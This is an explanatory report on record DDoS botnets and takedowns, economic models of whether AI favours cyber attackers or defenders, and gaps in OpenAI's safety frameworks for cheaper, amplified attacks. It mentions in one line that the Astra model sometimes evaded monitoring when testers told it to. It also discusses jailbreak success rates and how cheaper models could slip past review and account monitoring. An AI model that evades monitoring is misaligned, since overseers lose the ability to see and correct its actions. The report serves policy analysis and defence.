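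The two botnets carried out the largest attack on public record, which peaked at 31.4 terabits a second in November 2025 (Paganini, 2026, *Record-breaking 31.4 Tbps DDoS attack hits in November 2025, stopped by Cloudflare*). Cloudflare announced no larger attack in its reports on the first nine months of 2026.

### More devices or faster connections?

FastNetMon's *Terabit-Scale DDoS Mitigation* (2026), a post by a company that sells DDoS detection software, attributes the growth to both larger botnets and faster connections. Published figures allow a rough split. In September 2016 the French hosting company OVH reported an attack of 1 terabit a second from 145,000 devices, or 6.9 megabits a second each. For October 2025, Cloudflare gives 29.7 terabits a second and about 500,000 devices, or 59 megabits each. Between those dates:

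29.7 times the attack size ≈ 3.4 times the devices × 8.6 times the traffic per device

Because the factors multiply, logarithms are the natural way to divide the growth between them. The additional devices account for log 3.4 ÷ log 29.7, or a little over a third of the growth, and higher traffic per device accounts for the rest.

The result depends heavily on the device count. On 10 October 2025, Krebs cited an estimate of 300,000 devices. On 28 October, he cited one of at least 700,000 (KrebsOnSecurity, 2025). Akamai (2026), another company that sells protection, estimates that Aisuru and Kimwolf together have between one million and four million. The table compares each figure with the OVH attack, using 31.4 terabits a second for the last two rows and 29.7 for the others.

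| Devices in 2025 | Growth in devices | Growth in traffic per device | Share of growth from devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300,000 | 2.1 times | 14 times | 21% |
| 500,000 | 3.4 times | 8.6 times | 37% |
| 700,000 | 4.8 times | 6.2 times | 46% |
| 1 million | 6.9 times | 4.6 times | 56% |
| 4 million | 28 times | 1.1 times | 96% |

The last row is probably far too high, because it counts every device in both botnets as part of one attack. The starting figure is also uncertain. Bursztein notes that OVH's figure is well above what the researchers saw in other Mirai attacks. Google recorded 158,839 addresses in a later attack on Krebs's site. If that many devices had sent the 623 gigabits a second, each would have sent only 3.9 megabits a second, and on Cloudflare's count, traffic per device would have grown 15-fold by October 2025.

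Even a reliable figure for traffic per device would overstate the effect of faster home connections. About half of Mirai's devices were in South America and Southeast Asia, while in an Aisuru attack in October 2025, 11 of the 20 networks that sent the most traffic were American. If the American connections were faster, average traffic per device would have risen even if no country's broadband had improved. Cloudflare also found rented cloud servers among Aisuru's machines, and a cloud server may send far more traffic than a household camera.

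Cloudflare compares a flood of 12 terabits a second to the full bandwidth of 56,075 typical American homes, which implies 214 megabits a second per home. An average Aisuru device, at 59 megabits a second, would have used just over a quarter of that. But 214 megabits is probably a download speed, and attack traffic depends on upload speed, which is lower on many home connections. Without a matching figure for 2016, the comparison shows only that this much traffic per device is plausible today.

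Over shorter periods, recruiting devices clearly mattered more than faster connections. Aisuru's largest attack grew 4.7-fold between May and October 2025, and home broadband cannot have improved nearly that much in five months. Cloudflare reports that the botnet doubled in size within four weeks.

### What a record leaves out

Hardly anyone noticed the first attack of nearly 30 terabits a second, which lasted a few seconds and targeted a server designed to measure DDoS attacks. The record attack, which peaked at 31.4 terabits a second, lasted 35 seconds, and Cloudflare's systems blocked it automatically. Even if it had stayed at its peak rate throughout, it would have sent about 137 terabytes. An attack of only 6.1 gigabits a second would send as much over 49.7 hours, the length of the longest Mirai attack Cloudflare saw in the third quarter of 2026.

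In 2016, an attack of 0.6 terabits a second took Krebs's site offline for days, and Akamai stopped protecting it. In May 2025, Google's free protection service blocked a brief attack ten times that size on the same site.

The harm to a victim depends on whether the attack exceeds its capacity, and for how long. According to Cloudflare (2026), 100 megabits a second can overwhelm a server or website. A site that fails at that level is just as unreachable at 30 terabits a second, which is 300,000 times as much traffic. Growth in the largest attacks therefore adds victims mainly among large, well-defended networks, but each of those may serve thousands of customers.

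In September 2025, an Aisuru attack briefly knocked TCPShield offline, a service protecting more than 50,000 servers for the game Minecraft. Another attack sent it more than 15 terabits a second on 8 October. OVH, which carried TCPShield's traffic, then dropped TCPShield as a customer because the attacks had congested OVH's connections in Miami for weeks.

Very large attacks also harm people who share an Internet provider with the infected devices. An engineer at the company hosting TCPShield told Krebs that the outgoing traffic was slowing connections for American Internet customers who had no infected devices. About 500 gigabits a second had come through Comcast's network alone, although Comcast said it could handle the traffic. Faster home connections make this harm worse, and it can occur even when the target's defences work.

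There is no reliable total for the damage. In March 2026, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* mentioned victims who had lost tens of thousands of dollars. By May, the department cited losses of more than $1 million for some of Kimwolf's victims. Attack size also doesn't reflect the harm from renting out hijacked devices, which Aisuru's operators turned to in late 2025 so that other criminals' traffic would appear to come from ordinary homes.

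### Filtering capacity

Defenders can buy faster connections too. Cloudflare (2026) reports a network capacity of 500 terabits a second, about 16 times the record attack, although its customers' ordinary traffic uses some of that. Netscout, a competitor, doubled its filtering capacity to 33 terabits a second in July 2026 (Kerner, 2026, *Netscout doubles DDoS defense capacity to counter AI-driven botnets*). That raised its capacity from about half the record attack to slightly above it.

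Defenders pay far more than attackers. Robert Coelho, who has run protection services for game servers since Mirai's time, told Krebs that a company needed to spend at least a million dollars a month on network capacity alone to deal with Aisuru's attacks. As with spam botnets, the devices' owners pay for the connections the attackers use. Better connections between networks may also let more of an attack reach its target. Coelho thought the 15 terabits a second that reached TCPShield were only part of what Aisuru had sent, because some networks on the way could not carry it all.

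### Taking botnets down

When American authorities shut down a botnet called Rapper Bot in August 2025, competing botnets took over its devices. The takedown gave one of them, Aisuru, an unexpected boost. An engineer at Netscout told Krebs that even a cleaned device generally caught another infection within minutes of going back online.

In a larger operation on 19 March 2026, authorities in the United States, Canada and Germany acted against Aisuru, Kimwolf and two other botnets, JackSkid and Mossad. Together, the four had infected more than three million devices and issued over 300,000 attack commands. In May, Canadian police arrested a man suspected of running Kimwolf (KrebsOnSecurity, 2026).

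Cloudflare's counts of attacks above 1 terabit a second don't show a simple effect:

| Quarter of 2026 | Attacks above 1 terabit a second |
|---|---|
| January to March | 130 |
| April to June | 805 |
| July to September | 251 |

The number rose sixfold in the quarter after the operation and then fell by 69%. Cloudflare suggests the fall may be a result of the takedown, but a delay of several months makes that hard to confirm. Attackers also made more use of "reflection" in the spring, tricking ordinary servers into sending large replies to the victim. This can produce big floods without millions of household devices, so some of the 805 attacks may have had little to do with the four botnets.

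Smaller attacks became more common. Cloudflare blocked 18.2 million network-level attacks between July and September 2026, about three times as many as a year earlier, and 98% of them were below 1 gigabit per second. Woollacott (2026), in *‘Attackers are steering their botnets with greater precision and control’*, reported the opposite in early September, with fewer but more intense attacks. Companies see only the attacks on their own customers, so neither account necessarily describes the whole Internet.

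The seizure of control servers left many devices as easy to infect as before, and new botnets appeared within months. In August 2026 alone, Cloudflare blocked 57 petabytes of traffic that it classified as Mirai, a fifth of the network-level attack traffic it blocked that quarter. Publishing the flaw that Kimwolf used slowed that botnet somewhat in January 2026, but other botnets then copied the method.

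### Fixing the devices

Antonakakis and colleagues recommended in 2017 that manufacturers give each device its own random password, block unnecessary access from the Internet and install updates automatically. Since 2020, California law has required devices either to come with a unique password or to make the user set a new one at first use, and Britain banned universal default passwords on new consumer devices in 2024.

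The Mirai study provides the best evidence that such measures can work. Deutsche Telekom could update its customers' routers remotely and repaired them quickly after the November 2016 attack. The number of infected devices on Telefónica's network in Colombia fell by 98.5% in five months, which suggests the company intervened.

The laws' effect is harder to see in the attack figures, since the record attacks of 2025 came after both laws took effect. The laws cover only new products sold in those places, while botnets also infect older devices and devices sold elsewhere. Attackers have also found ways to get in without a default password. In April 2025, Aisuru's operators reportedly broke into the server that the router manufacturer Totolink used to distribute updates, the usual remedy for security flaws, and used it to spread their program.

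In the most recent takedown, announced on 2 November 2026, Google and its partners dismantled a botnet of more than 1.3 million Android TV boxes that committed advertising fraud and rented out their owners' connections. According to KrebsOnSecurity, the boxes were sold with the malicious software already installed.

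## Models of who gains when attack and defence both get cheaper, 2018 to 2026

Faster Internet connections helped both botnets and the companies that filter their traffic. AI can also make both attack and defence cheaper, and since 2018 researchers have built several models to work out which side gains more.

In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) expected AI to expand existing threats, introduce new ones and change the typical character of attacks. Existing threats would expand because AI systems are often efficient (they do a task faster or more cheaply than a person) and scalable (more computing power or more copies let them do it many more times). More people could then carry out a familiar attack, each could do it more often, and more targets would be worth the effort. One example of a new threat was imitating a real person's voice, which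 most people can't do convincingly without software. They also expected typical attacks to become more effective, more precisely targeted and harder to trace.

The first group is broader than amplification because it also includes new attackers gaining capabilities. The groups also overlap. For example, mass spear phishing appears in the report as both an expanded threat and a change in the character of threats.

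All three predictions carried the condition "absent the development of adequate defenses". Brundage and colleagues discussed the long-term balance between attackers and defenders but reached no conclusion about it.

### Followers catch up while leaders move ahead

The balance is hard to predict partly because cheaper AI helps strong and weak actors at the same time. In *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency*, Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe (2020) asked what would happen if AI models needed less data to learn. They described an access effect, where more actors could build a model of a given quality, and a performance effect, where each actor could build a better model from the same data. Deepfakes, convincing fake videos of real people, illustrate the access effect. They would be much less disruptive if each one required thousands of hours of footage, but by 2020 one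 system needed as few as 32 frames.

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, applied the same idea to developers' spending on computing. Their illustration involves a large investor, a company with a moderate budget and an individual. A model gains "Capability X" once its performance passes a threshold. The table adds invented numbers to this illustration. The actors always spend $100 million, $10 million and $1 million respectively, and the cost of any given level of performance falls tenfold in each period.

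| Period | Cost of Capability X | Who can afford it | Initial cost of the large investor's current model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1 billion | nobody | $100 million |
| 1 | $100 million | large investor | $1 billion |
| 2 | $10 million | large investor and company | $10 billion |
| 3 | $1 million | all three | $100 billion |

By period 3, the individual has the capabilities that only the large investor had in period 1, but the large investor's model is now far better. If Capability X is dangerous, the large investor will probably discover it first and has two periods to prepare before individuals can build it. Pilz and colleagues suggest using this head start for defence, such as by finding software flaws before people with weaker models can exploit them. In 2026, Mozilla similarly used Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox before the model's public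 release, according to *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026).

One of the paper's examples allows a rough estimate of the head start. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, so the cost halved about every six months. At that rate, an actor with a tenth of the leader's budget is about 21 months behind, and one with a hundredth is about three and a half years behind. The cost of other kinds of AI may fall at a different rate.

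The head start disappears if the leader publishes its model's parameters (the numbers that training produces) or if someone steals them. It also shrinks when a task has a performance ceiling, because followers keep improving after the leader has stopped. But the leader can still run more copies of its model. In practice, leaders have extended their advantage by raising their spending faster than others and keeping their methods secret.

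Even a long head start helps only if defence is possible and someone uses the time to build it. Pilz and colleagues note that large developers may not build defences unless governments pay for them. They also doubt that the approach would work in parts of biology, where a very capable model might not find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a somewhat weaker model. Tucker and colleagues had also concluded that the net effect on misuse depends on how far defences improve and how widely people adopt them.

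### Ten flaws and two searchers

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, considered an attacker and a defender of equal technical ability. Both search the same software for unknown flaws. The attacker gains a "zero-day", a flaw that the software's developers and users don't know about, by finding one that the defender has missed. If the software has *N* flaws, the attacker finds *A* of them and the defender finds *D*, then:

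expected zero-days = A × (1 − D/N)

D/N is the chance that the defender has also found a given flaw in the attacker's collection. The table shows the result for ten flaws when both sides make equal effort and each unit of effort finds one flaw.

| Effort on each side | Chance that the defender has missed a given flaw | Expected zero-days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0.9 |
| 2 | 80% | 1.6 |
| 4 | 60% | 2.4 |
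| 5 | 50% | 2.5 |
| 8 | 20% | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0% | 0 |

More searching by both sides favours the attacker at first, because the two seldom find the same flaws and most of the attacker's discoveries are useful. The advantage shifts to the defender once both search so much that the defender has already found nearly everything. Carlini and colleagues later saw this pattern, called offensive-then-defensive scaling, in the history of fuzzing.

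Garfinkel and Dafoe treat a more efficient search tool as an increase in effort on both sides. Doubling everyone's output helps the attacker if each side was finding two of the ten flaws, because the expected zero-days rise from 1.6 to 2.4, but it helps the defender if each side was finding four, because they fall from 2.4 to 1.6. An attacker who always makes twice the defender's effort does better, with five zero-days when the defender finds five flaws, but has none when the defender finds all ten.

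The pattern requires that the defender can eventually cover every weak point and that covering a point stops attacks there. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that this holds for a ship that fires interceptors at incoming missiles. Suppose each interceptor has an 80% chance of destroying its target, and half of the surviving missiles hit the ship (both figures are invented). Ten missiles against ten interceptors produce one hit on average, and 100 against 100 produce ten. In theory, enough interceptors would form a wall around the ship, but in practice they would get in each other's way.

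For software, the model assumes that there is a fixed number of flaws, that the attacker and defender find them independently, and that each unit of effort finds the same number until none are left. It also assumes that a flaw is useless to the attacker once the defender finds it, which in effect means that the defender fixes it on every machine.

Relaxing the second assumption helps the defender, because two sides using similar tools will find more flaws in common. When each side makes two discoveries, the assumption implies that the defender will have found 20% of the flaws the attacker finds. If similar tools raised this to 60%, the expected number of zero-days would fall from 1.6 to 0.8.

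The assumption of steady returns probably overstates defenders' prospects, since fuzzing needs exponentially more computing to find each additional flaw. Garfinkel and Dafoe report that diminishing returns don't remove the basic pattern. But they could make the later, defensive stage unreachable on any realistic budget. Because nobody knows how many flaws a real program contains, a defender can't use the model to tell whether the next improvement in tools will help or hurt.

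### Owners who patch late

The last assumption fails for many organisations. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, call them "trailing-edge organizations". They rely on old software, have too few security staff and install patches slowly. The paper cites a British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks.

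The main example is the credit-reporting company Equifax. In March 2017, the developers of Apache Struts, a free tool for building web applications, announced a serious flaw in it. Equifax started patching at once but overlooked an old application, which attackers began using in May to steal records on about 148 million Americans. An audit years earlier had recommended automatic patching and a reliable inventory of the company's systems.

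A small extension of Garfinkel and Dafoe's formula shows why this matters. Suppose an owner has installed only 30% of the available patches when an attack comes, and attackers can work out every flaw from its patch (both are invented and the second is pessimistic). The owner is then exposed to the attacker's zero-days and also to 70% of the flaws that the defender has found:

usable flaws = A × (1 − D/N) + 0.7 × D

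With ten flaws and equal effort by attacker and defender, the number of usable flaws rises from 1.6 at one unit of effort to 6.0 at five and 7.0 at ten. This owner is far worse off when every flaw is found than when both sides hardly search. For an owner who has installed 95% of the patches, the number falls from 2.75 at five units to 0.5 at ten. Defensive scaling therefore depends on how quickly owners patch as well as on how many flaws the defender finds.

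Murphy and Stone argue mainly from economics. They think many poorly defended companies have escaped serious attacks because skilled attackers are scarce and have better targets. If AI does more of the work of an attack, these companies may become worth attacking, just as cheaper exploits can make less popular software a target.

They also consider how AI could help such companies, for example by keeping an up-to-date list of a company's systems, which might have revealed Equifax's forgotten application. Companies would also benefit without any effort of their own when their suppliers used AI to write safer software. Faster repairs by software makers would help less, because they already fix most reported flaws in time. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, says 96.9% of those it reports are fixed within its deadline. The delay comes later, when each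 company must test and install the patch on its own unusual mix of systems.

The argument is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. Surveys and famous break-ins show that slow patching is common and can be disastrous, but not how many companies attackers have ignored because of cost. That number determines how many more would become targets if attacks were cheaper.

### Software that keeps changing

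Most developers keep adding code, so assuming a fixed number of flaws is reasonable only for software that nobody changes. *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Yun, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) models flaws as a queue. New flaws join the queue, and each leaves when a defender patches it or an attacker exploits it. Attackers exploit more flaws when the queue is longer.

In one example, five flaws arrive per unit of time and defenders can patch up to 2.5. If AI makes arrivals, attacks and patching four times faster, the typical number of flaws waiting to be patched does not change, but successful exploits rise from 2.06 to 8.24 per unit of time. If AI speeds up only arrivals and attacks, exploits rise to 13.23.

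These figures look too low. If five flaws arrive and defenders patch at most 2.5, attackers must exploit at least 2.5 once the queue has settled. That minimum rises to 10 when everything is four times as fast, and to 17.5 when everything except patching is. The main conclusion still holds, because speeding up every process fourfold must produce four times as many exploits in the same period.

This prediction depends heavily on the assumption that AI also quadruples the rate at which flaws arrive. If five flaws still arrive per unit of time while attackers and defenders both work four times as fast, defenders can patch up to ten and easily keep up. The model's equations then give only about 0.1 exploits per unit of time, far fewer than before AI. Yun and colleagues tested their model against more than 4,400 vulnerabilities that OSS-Fuzz had found, and it reproduced the size of the backlog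 well. Those records contain dates of discovery and repair but not of attacks, so they can't be used to test the prediction about exploits.

Whether AI makes flaws arrive faster depends on what counts as an arrival. Faghani (2026), in *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation*, separates the discovery of old flaws from the creation of new ones:

change in undiscovered flaws = new flaws − discoveries − flaws removed in other ways

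As an invented example, suppose a company's software has 1,200 undiscovered flaws, and its staff find 20 a month and can fix 30. An AI tool triples the discoveries to 60, so about 30 known flaws go unfixed in the first month. As the old flaws run out, discoveries fall to the rate at which new code adds flaws. The staff will eventually clear the backlog if new code adds ten flaws a month, but if it adds 40, the backlog will keep growing until they fix flaws faster or write safer code. AI could raise or lower the number of new flaws. Murphy and Stone expect AI review to reduce the bugs in each line of code, but they take no position on whether a larger volume of code will outweigh this.

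Faghani concludes that finding flaws faster can increase risk if repairs don't keep pace. This follows almost directly from the model's assumption that only known, unfixed flaws create risk. The assumption is realistic when attackers can learn about a flaw from its discovery, or would soon find it themselves. But if only the owner knows about a flaw and attackers are no closer to finding it, discovering it has not made it more dangerous.

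Faghani also simulated 260 connected systems with discovery running at eight times its normal speed. Doubling repair capacity reduced the spread of break-ins more than segmentation did (dividing a network so that an intruder can't move through it easily). The abstract suggests that segmentation helps more in networks of this kind. The simulation used no data from real companies, so neither ranking is a reliable guide to spending.

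Speeding up only one part of the defence may achieve little. In *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026), defenders must find and patch flaws faster than attackers' activity grows, and the slower of these two steps is the bottleneck. With a fixed budget, balancing the two steps minimises the expected number of exploits.

The number of break-ins is only part of the harm, since the time an intruder has inside also matters. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) separates the two. An attacker and a defender race to find a flaw, and if the attacker wins, damage accumulates until the defender repairs the system:

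expected loss = chance that the attacker is first × damage per day × days until repair

If the attacker needs 20 days on average to find a flaw and the defender needs ten, the attacker finds it first a third of the time. Doubling both speeds leaves that chance unchanged, but if repairs are also twice as fast, the expected loss from each flaw halves. That reduction disappears if the attacker uses the same AI to do twice as much damage per day. In this model the attacker also sees how much the defender has invested before choosing how hard to search, so a strong defence can help by discouraging the attempt.

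### Adding more layers

A flaw in one program is rarely enough for an attacker, who may also have to get past a firewall, a second login step and software that looks for unusual behaviour. In *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, a paper for the Workshop on the Economics of Information Security, Lohn (2026) asked how many such layers a defender would need if AI greatly increased the number of attacks.

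Copies of a worm all try the same thing, so a defence that stops one copy usually stops them all. Lohn considers attackers who are inventive enough that each attempt differs from the others. If each of *n* defences fails with probability *p*, and attackers make *N* independent attempts, then:

chance of at least one breach = 1 − (1 − pⁿ)ᴺ

If each defence fails 43% of the time, ten defences hold the chance of a breach from five attacks to about 0.1%. Each additional defence lets the owner withstand 2.3 times as many attacks at the same risk, so the number of attacks the owner can withstand grows exponentially with the number of defences. Three more defences offset a tenfold increase in attacks, and 17 more offset a millionfold increase. If each defence fails only 10% of the time, six more are enough for a millionfold increase.

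This result holds only if the defences fail independently. If one attack in 10,000 uses a stolen administrator password that opens every layer, 100,000 attacks will cause about ten breaches however many layers there are. Real defences often share such weaknesses, for example when the same company supplies several of them.

Defences can also work by delaying an attacker until someone notices. In that version of the model, speeding up both sides equally doesn't change the chance that a single attack succeeds, although faster attackers can try more often. Changing their relative speed has a much larger effect. With 20 layers and a defender who detects intruders as quickly as they get past one layer, an attack has about a one in 500 million chance of succeeding. If the defender becomes half as fast relative to the attacker, the chance rises to about one in 22,000.

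Lohn also models attackers who learn. Once an attacker breaks a defence, it stays broken for that attacker until the defender catches them. In one example, 100,000 separate attackers face 15 defences. An attacker needs about 20 attempts to break each defence, and each attempt carries a 5% risk of detection. The chance that at least one attacker gets through all 15 is just under 5%. Doubling any one of the number of defences, the attempts needed to break each one or the detection rate would cut that chance to around one in 100 million. Under the same formula, halving the detection rate to 2.5% would make a breach almost certain.

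In this example, attackers don't share what they learn, and the defender repairs every broken defence after catching an intruder. Trailing-edge organisations are unlikely to meet the second condition. Equifax took 76 days to notice its intruders, and only 40% of the businesses in the British survey used two-factor authentication, a common second layer of defence.

*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) reviews nine arguments for an attacker's advantage and nine for a defender's, and finds no single answer to which side AI would favour. Small organisations can't afford large security teams or the most talented staff. AI could make additional layers of security cheaper for them to run, but each layer may slow down ordinary work, which would limit how many a business will accept.

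## How AI safety frameworks treat amplified harm, 2023 to 2026

Nobody can yet calculate whether a cheaper AI model would help attackers or defenders more, but its developer still has to decide whether to release it. Several large developers make that decision under a safety framework, a document in which the company commits to testing models for dangerous capabilities and adding safeguards when a model reaches a set level. To test how far these frameworks cover amplification, suppose a new model can do exactly what its predecessor could, at a hundredth of the cost. Would the company have to treat it as more dangerous?

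### High, Critical and "net new"

OpenAI has had a framework since December 2023, and the current version is the *Preparedness Framework* (2025). It covers severe harm, meaning death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It sets two levels of capability. High capabilities "significantly increase existing risk vectors for severe harm", while Critical ones could create "a qualitatively new threat vector", meaning a route to such harm that has no close precedent. Amplification therefore belongs under High if it is large enough. A model at High needs sufficient safeguards before release, and a model at Critical also needs them during development.

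OpenAI uses five criteria to decide which areas of risk to track. One is that the harmful outcome must be "net new", which means that people could not achieve it without the most advanced AI, "including at that scale, by that threat actor, or for that cost". The comparison is with the tools of about 2021. Suppose a wave of break-ins would have cost $10 million with those tools and costs $100,000 with the most advanced AI. By this wording, the wave is net new even if every break-in uses a familiar method.

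Efficiency gains can easily meet that test, but OpenAI uses it to choose areas, not to judge individual models. A model's level depends on the threshold for each area, and some thresholds depend more on cost than others.

| Area | What a model must do to reach High | Could a fall in cost be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | help people with basic training create known threats, beyond what 2021 tools allowed | only if cost was what stopped them |
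| Cybersecurity | remove bottlenecks to scaling attacks, including by automating them | yes, if cost was the bottleneck |
| AI self-improvement | help as much as a capable mid-career engineer assisting every OpenAI researcher | yes, if cost had kept most researchers from using the model |

The cybersecurity threshold comes closest to throughput uplift. OpenAI warns that a model could upset the balance between attack and defence by "scaling the volume of existing cyberattacks". If each attack cost $50,000 with the old model and costs $500 with the new one, a bottleneck may well have gone. But if criminals are short of people to move stolen money, as in Herley's example of money mules, the same fall in cost eases the constraint much less.

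*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 text, called this threshold vague and objected to the word "automating". AI might make human attackers far more productive well before it could replace them, a prospect the commentary described as frightening. OpenAI's wording is "including by automating", so automation could be just one way to remove a bottleneck. But OpenAI's only examples involve automation, and a company that wanted to avoid the High level could easily read them as the whole definition.

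For AI self-improvement, OpenAI treats enough acceleration of a familiar process as a new kind of danger. One of the two ways to reach its Critical capability level is to produce a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and to keep up that pace for several months. For example, the step from OpenAI's o1 model to o3 would take just four weeks. OpenAI reasons that new capabilities and risks could then emerge faster than its oversight could deal with them.

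Cybersecurity has no such provision. To reach Critical there, a model must find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack from a general instruction. A fall in cost cannot meet either condition, so if the predecessor in the test case was already at High, its successor is at High too, no matter how much cheaper it is.

### How a cheaper model could escape review

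A cheaper model may not get a full review. OpenAI tests every frontier (most advanced) model it plans to release, but it has a lighter rule for models derived from others. Developers often make a model cheaper to run by distillation (training a smaller model to imitate it) or quantisation (storing its parameters less precisely). If the original was below High, the derived model ordinarily needs no additional safety measures, "barring reason to believe a significant increase in capability has occurred".

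This rule makes sense when the original lacked the dangerous ability. It works badly if the original was below High because attacks with it cost too much to repeat at scale. The cheaper copy would then make those attacks affordable at scale without any increase in capability that might prompt a review.

A price cut or a faster setting doesn't involve a new model. OpenAI does review significant changes in how it offers an existing model, such as letting customers fine-tune it, releasing its parameters or adding significant features. These examples don't include price or speed, though the list is not exhaustive.

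The tests are designed to find the most that a determined attacker could get out of a model. OpenAI tests a version that almost never refuses, using the most capable settings and the best available supporting software. This is a sound way to look for a dangerous ability. But unless testers also report a measure such as expected cost per success, two models that solve the same tasks get the same score even if one costs a hundred times as much to run.

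Safeguards can also weaken without anyone changing them. One argument OpenAI accepts for releasing a dangerous model is that monitoring will catch malicious users before they reach an unacceptable scale of harm. Suppose, using invented figures, that a user spends $1,000 a day on attempts that cost $10 each, and the company takes two days to catch the account. The user makes 200 attempts. If the cost falls to ten cents per attempt, the same user makes 20,000 in that time, unless another limit stops them. To keep the total at 200, the company would have to catch the account in about 29 minutes.

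OpenAI expects most releases to need few safeguards beyond those it tested for earlier releases. In the test case, it would be a mistake to rely on those earlier tests for any safeguard whose value depends on how much a user can do before someone intervenes.

### Astra reaches Critical

The Critical level had its first practical test in August 2026. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical cybersecurity capabilities in Astra, a model still in development. OpenAI had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than High. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring all agentic use of the model.

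After more tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded on 1 September that Astra did meet the Critical threshold. In expert-led assessments, the model found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the underlying machine. It also found several flaws in an operating system and used them to turn an ordinary user's access into full control.

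Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can develop exploits for known vulnerabilities. Because some of the answers might have been in its training data, OpenAI built another test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. Astra succeeded much more often than Sol and needed far fewer output tokens, the pieces of text a model writes, which developers usually charge for. It also exploited two flaws that nobody had reported.

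Astra was therefore both more able and more efficient than Sol, but only its new abilities counted towards the Critical level. If a model had only matched Sol's results with a hundredth of the tokens, OpenAI would have had no grounds under the definition to move it from High to Critical. Using fewer tokens also doesn't guarantee cheaper attacks, since a developer may charge more per token.

OpenAI released the model two days later as GPT-6 Astra, with restricted access to its most advanced cybersecurity functions. The company judged the remaining risk acceptable partly because the model refused 91.5% of forbidden requests in tests that tried to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for Sol. The share that got through fell almost fivefold, from 41% to 8.5%. If attackers could also afford a hundred times as many requests, they would still get about 21 times as many forbidden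 answers as before. This hypothetical calculation leaves out OpenAI's other protections, including investigations of suspicious accounts and software that screens requests. But it shows that if the cost of requests falls far enough, attackers can get more forbidden answers even after a company has improved a safeguard considerably.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the release, described Astra as better aligned than Sol but harder to monitor. Astra sometimes evaded monitoring when testers told it to.

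### The promised rewrite

In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. It also committed to halting further development of such a model until it had specified adequate safeguards.

In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, OpenAI promised to "evolve our Preparedness Framework". After its models broke into Hugging Face, the company had stopped one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks. Its largest planned training run was still on hold, and smaller-scale training continued under stricter controls. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* that OpenAI was rewriting the framework because models were approaching or reaching thresholds that mostly dated from 2023. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. Four days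 later, before it had finished the update, it declared Astra Critical under the old definition.

Whether OpenAI kept its commitment to specify safeguards depends on what counts as specifying them. It had described stricter controls in blog posts and applied them before the final decision on Astra, but it had not published the framework update it had expected to make first.

By 28 September, OpenAI was "working on a framework to codify" practices concerning safety cases, according to *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. Safety cases are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system's risks are acceptable. OpenAI wants something like a safety case before any major training run of the kind it had paused. In November it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, an account of its safeguards from training to release. It does not appear to have published a new Preparedness Framework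 by early December 2026.

The changes OpenAI announced in August dealt with monitoring, alignment and the security of its research systems. They would help prevent a powerful model from acting without permission, but none addressed the cost or volume of attacks.

### Rules that mention scale

OpenAI also has a *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, which explains how the company complies with California's law on frontier AI and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. The cyber risks it covers include "significantly increasing the potential impact achieved in offensive cyber operations", including through "attack scaling". On its face, that covers a model that only makes familiar attacks cheaper.

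The document then sorts models into tiers, where the cheaper model in the test case is harder to place. Tier 1 covers help with known methods of attack. Tier 2 covers "substantial capability uplift to small organizations" by removing bottlenecks. Its examples include the ability to "automate and scale the volume of existing cyberattacks" together with technical novelty in finding and exploiting flaws. The cheaper model lacks that novelty, so it would stay in tier 1 if the examples are requirements, but it could fall in tier 2 if the main description is enough.

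The document's definition of severe harm includes risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. These thresholds are far lower than those in the Preparedness Framework, but amplification often produces many small incidents. If a model helped commit 100,000 frauds of $20,000 each, victims would lose $2 billion in total, but each fraud would fall far below the threshold. OpenAI could still count these frauds as severe harm, because the definition uses the word "including", but its only numerical thresholds are for a single incident.

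The Preparedness Framework sets no such condition, but another of its five criteria has a similar effect because it requires that the harm be felt immediately or be impossible to remedy. A gradual rise in ordinary fraud would be hard to fit under that criterion, since banks can refund some victims and the total becomes clear only after months.

In April 2025, for example, OpenAI removed persuasion from the areas it tracks because the risks didn't meet the criteria. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would instead restrict political uses through its terms of service and monitor how people used its models. "Harmful manipulation" returned as a risk category in the 2026 document, but OpenAI calls its approach exploratory and thinks monitoring after release will usually work better than testing beforehand. This has some merit for amplified harm, because a test can show how persuasive one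 message is but not how many messages people will send. However, monitoring detects the volume only once the harm has started.

Another provision in the same document is more useful for the test case. When OpenAI accepts a risk, it has to record its reasons and the foreseeable conditions under which they might no longer hold. A large fall in the cost of running the model would be an obvious one. If OpenAI listed that condition and it later occurred, the company could have to reassess a model it had already approved, even if the model's capabilities had not changed.

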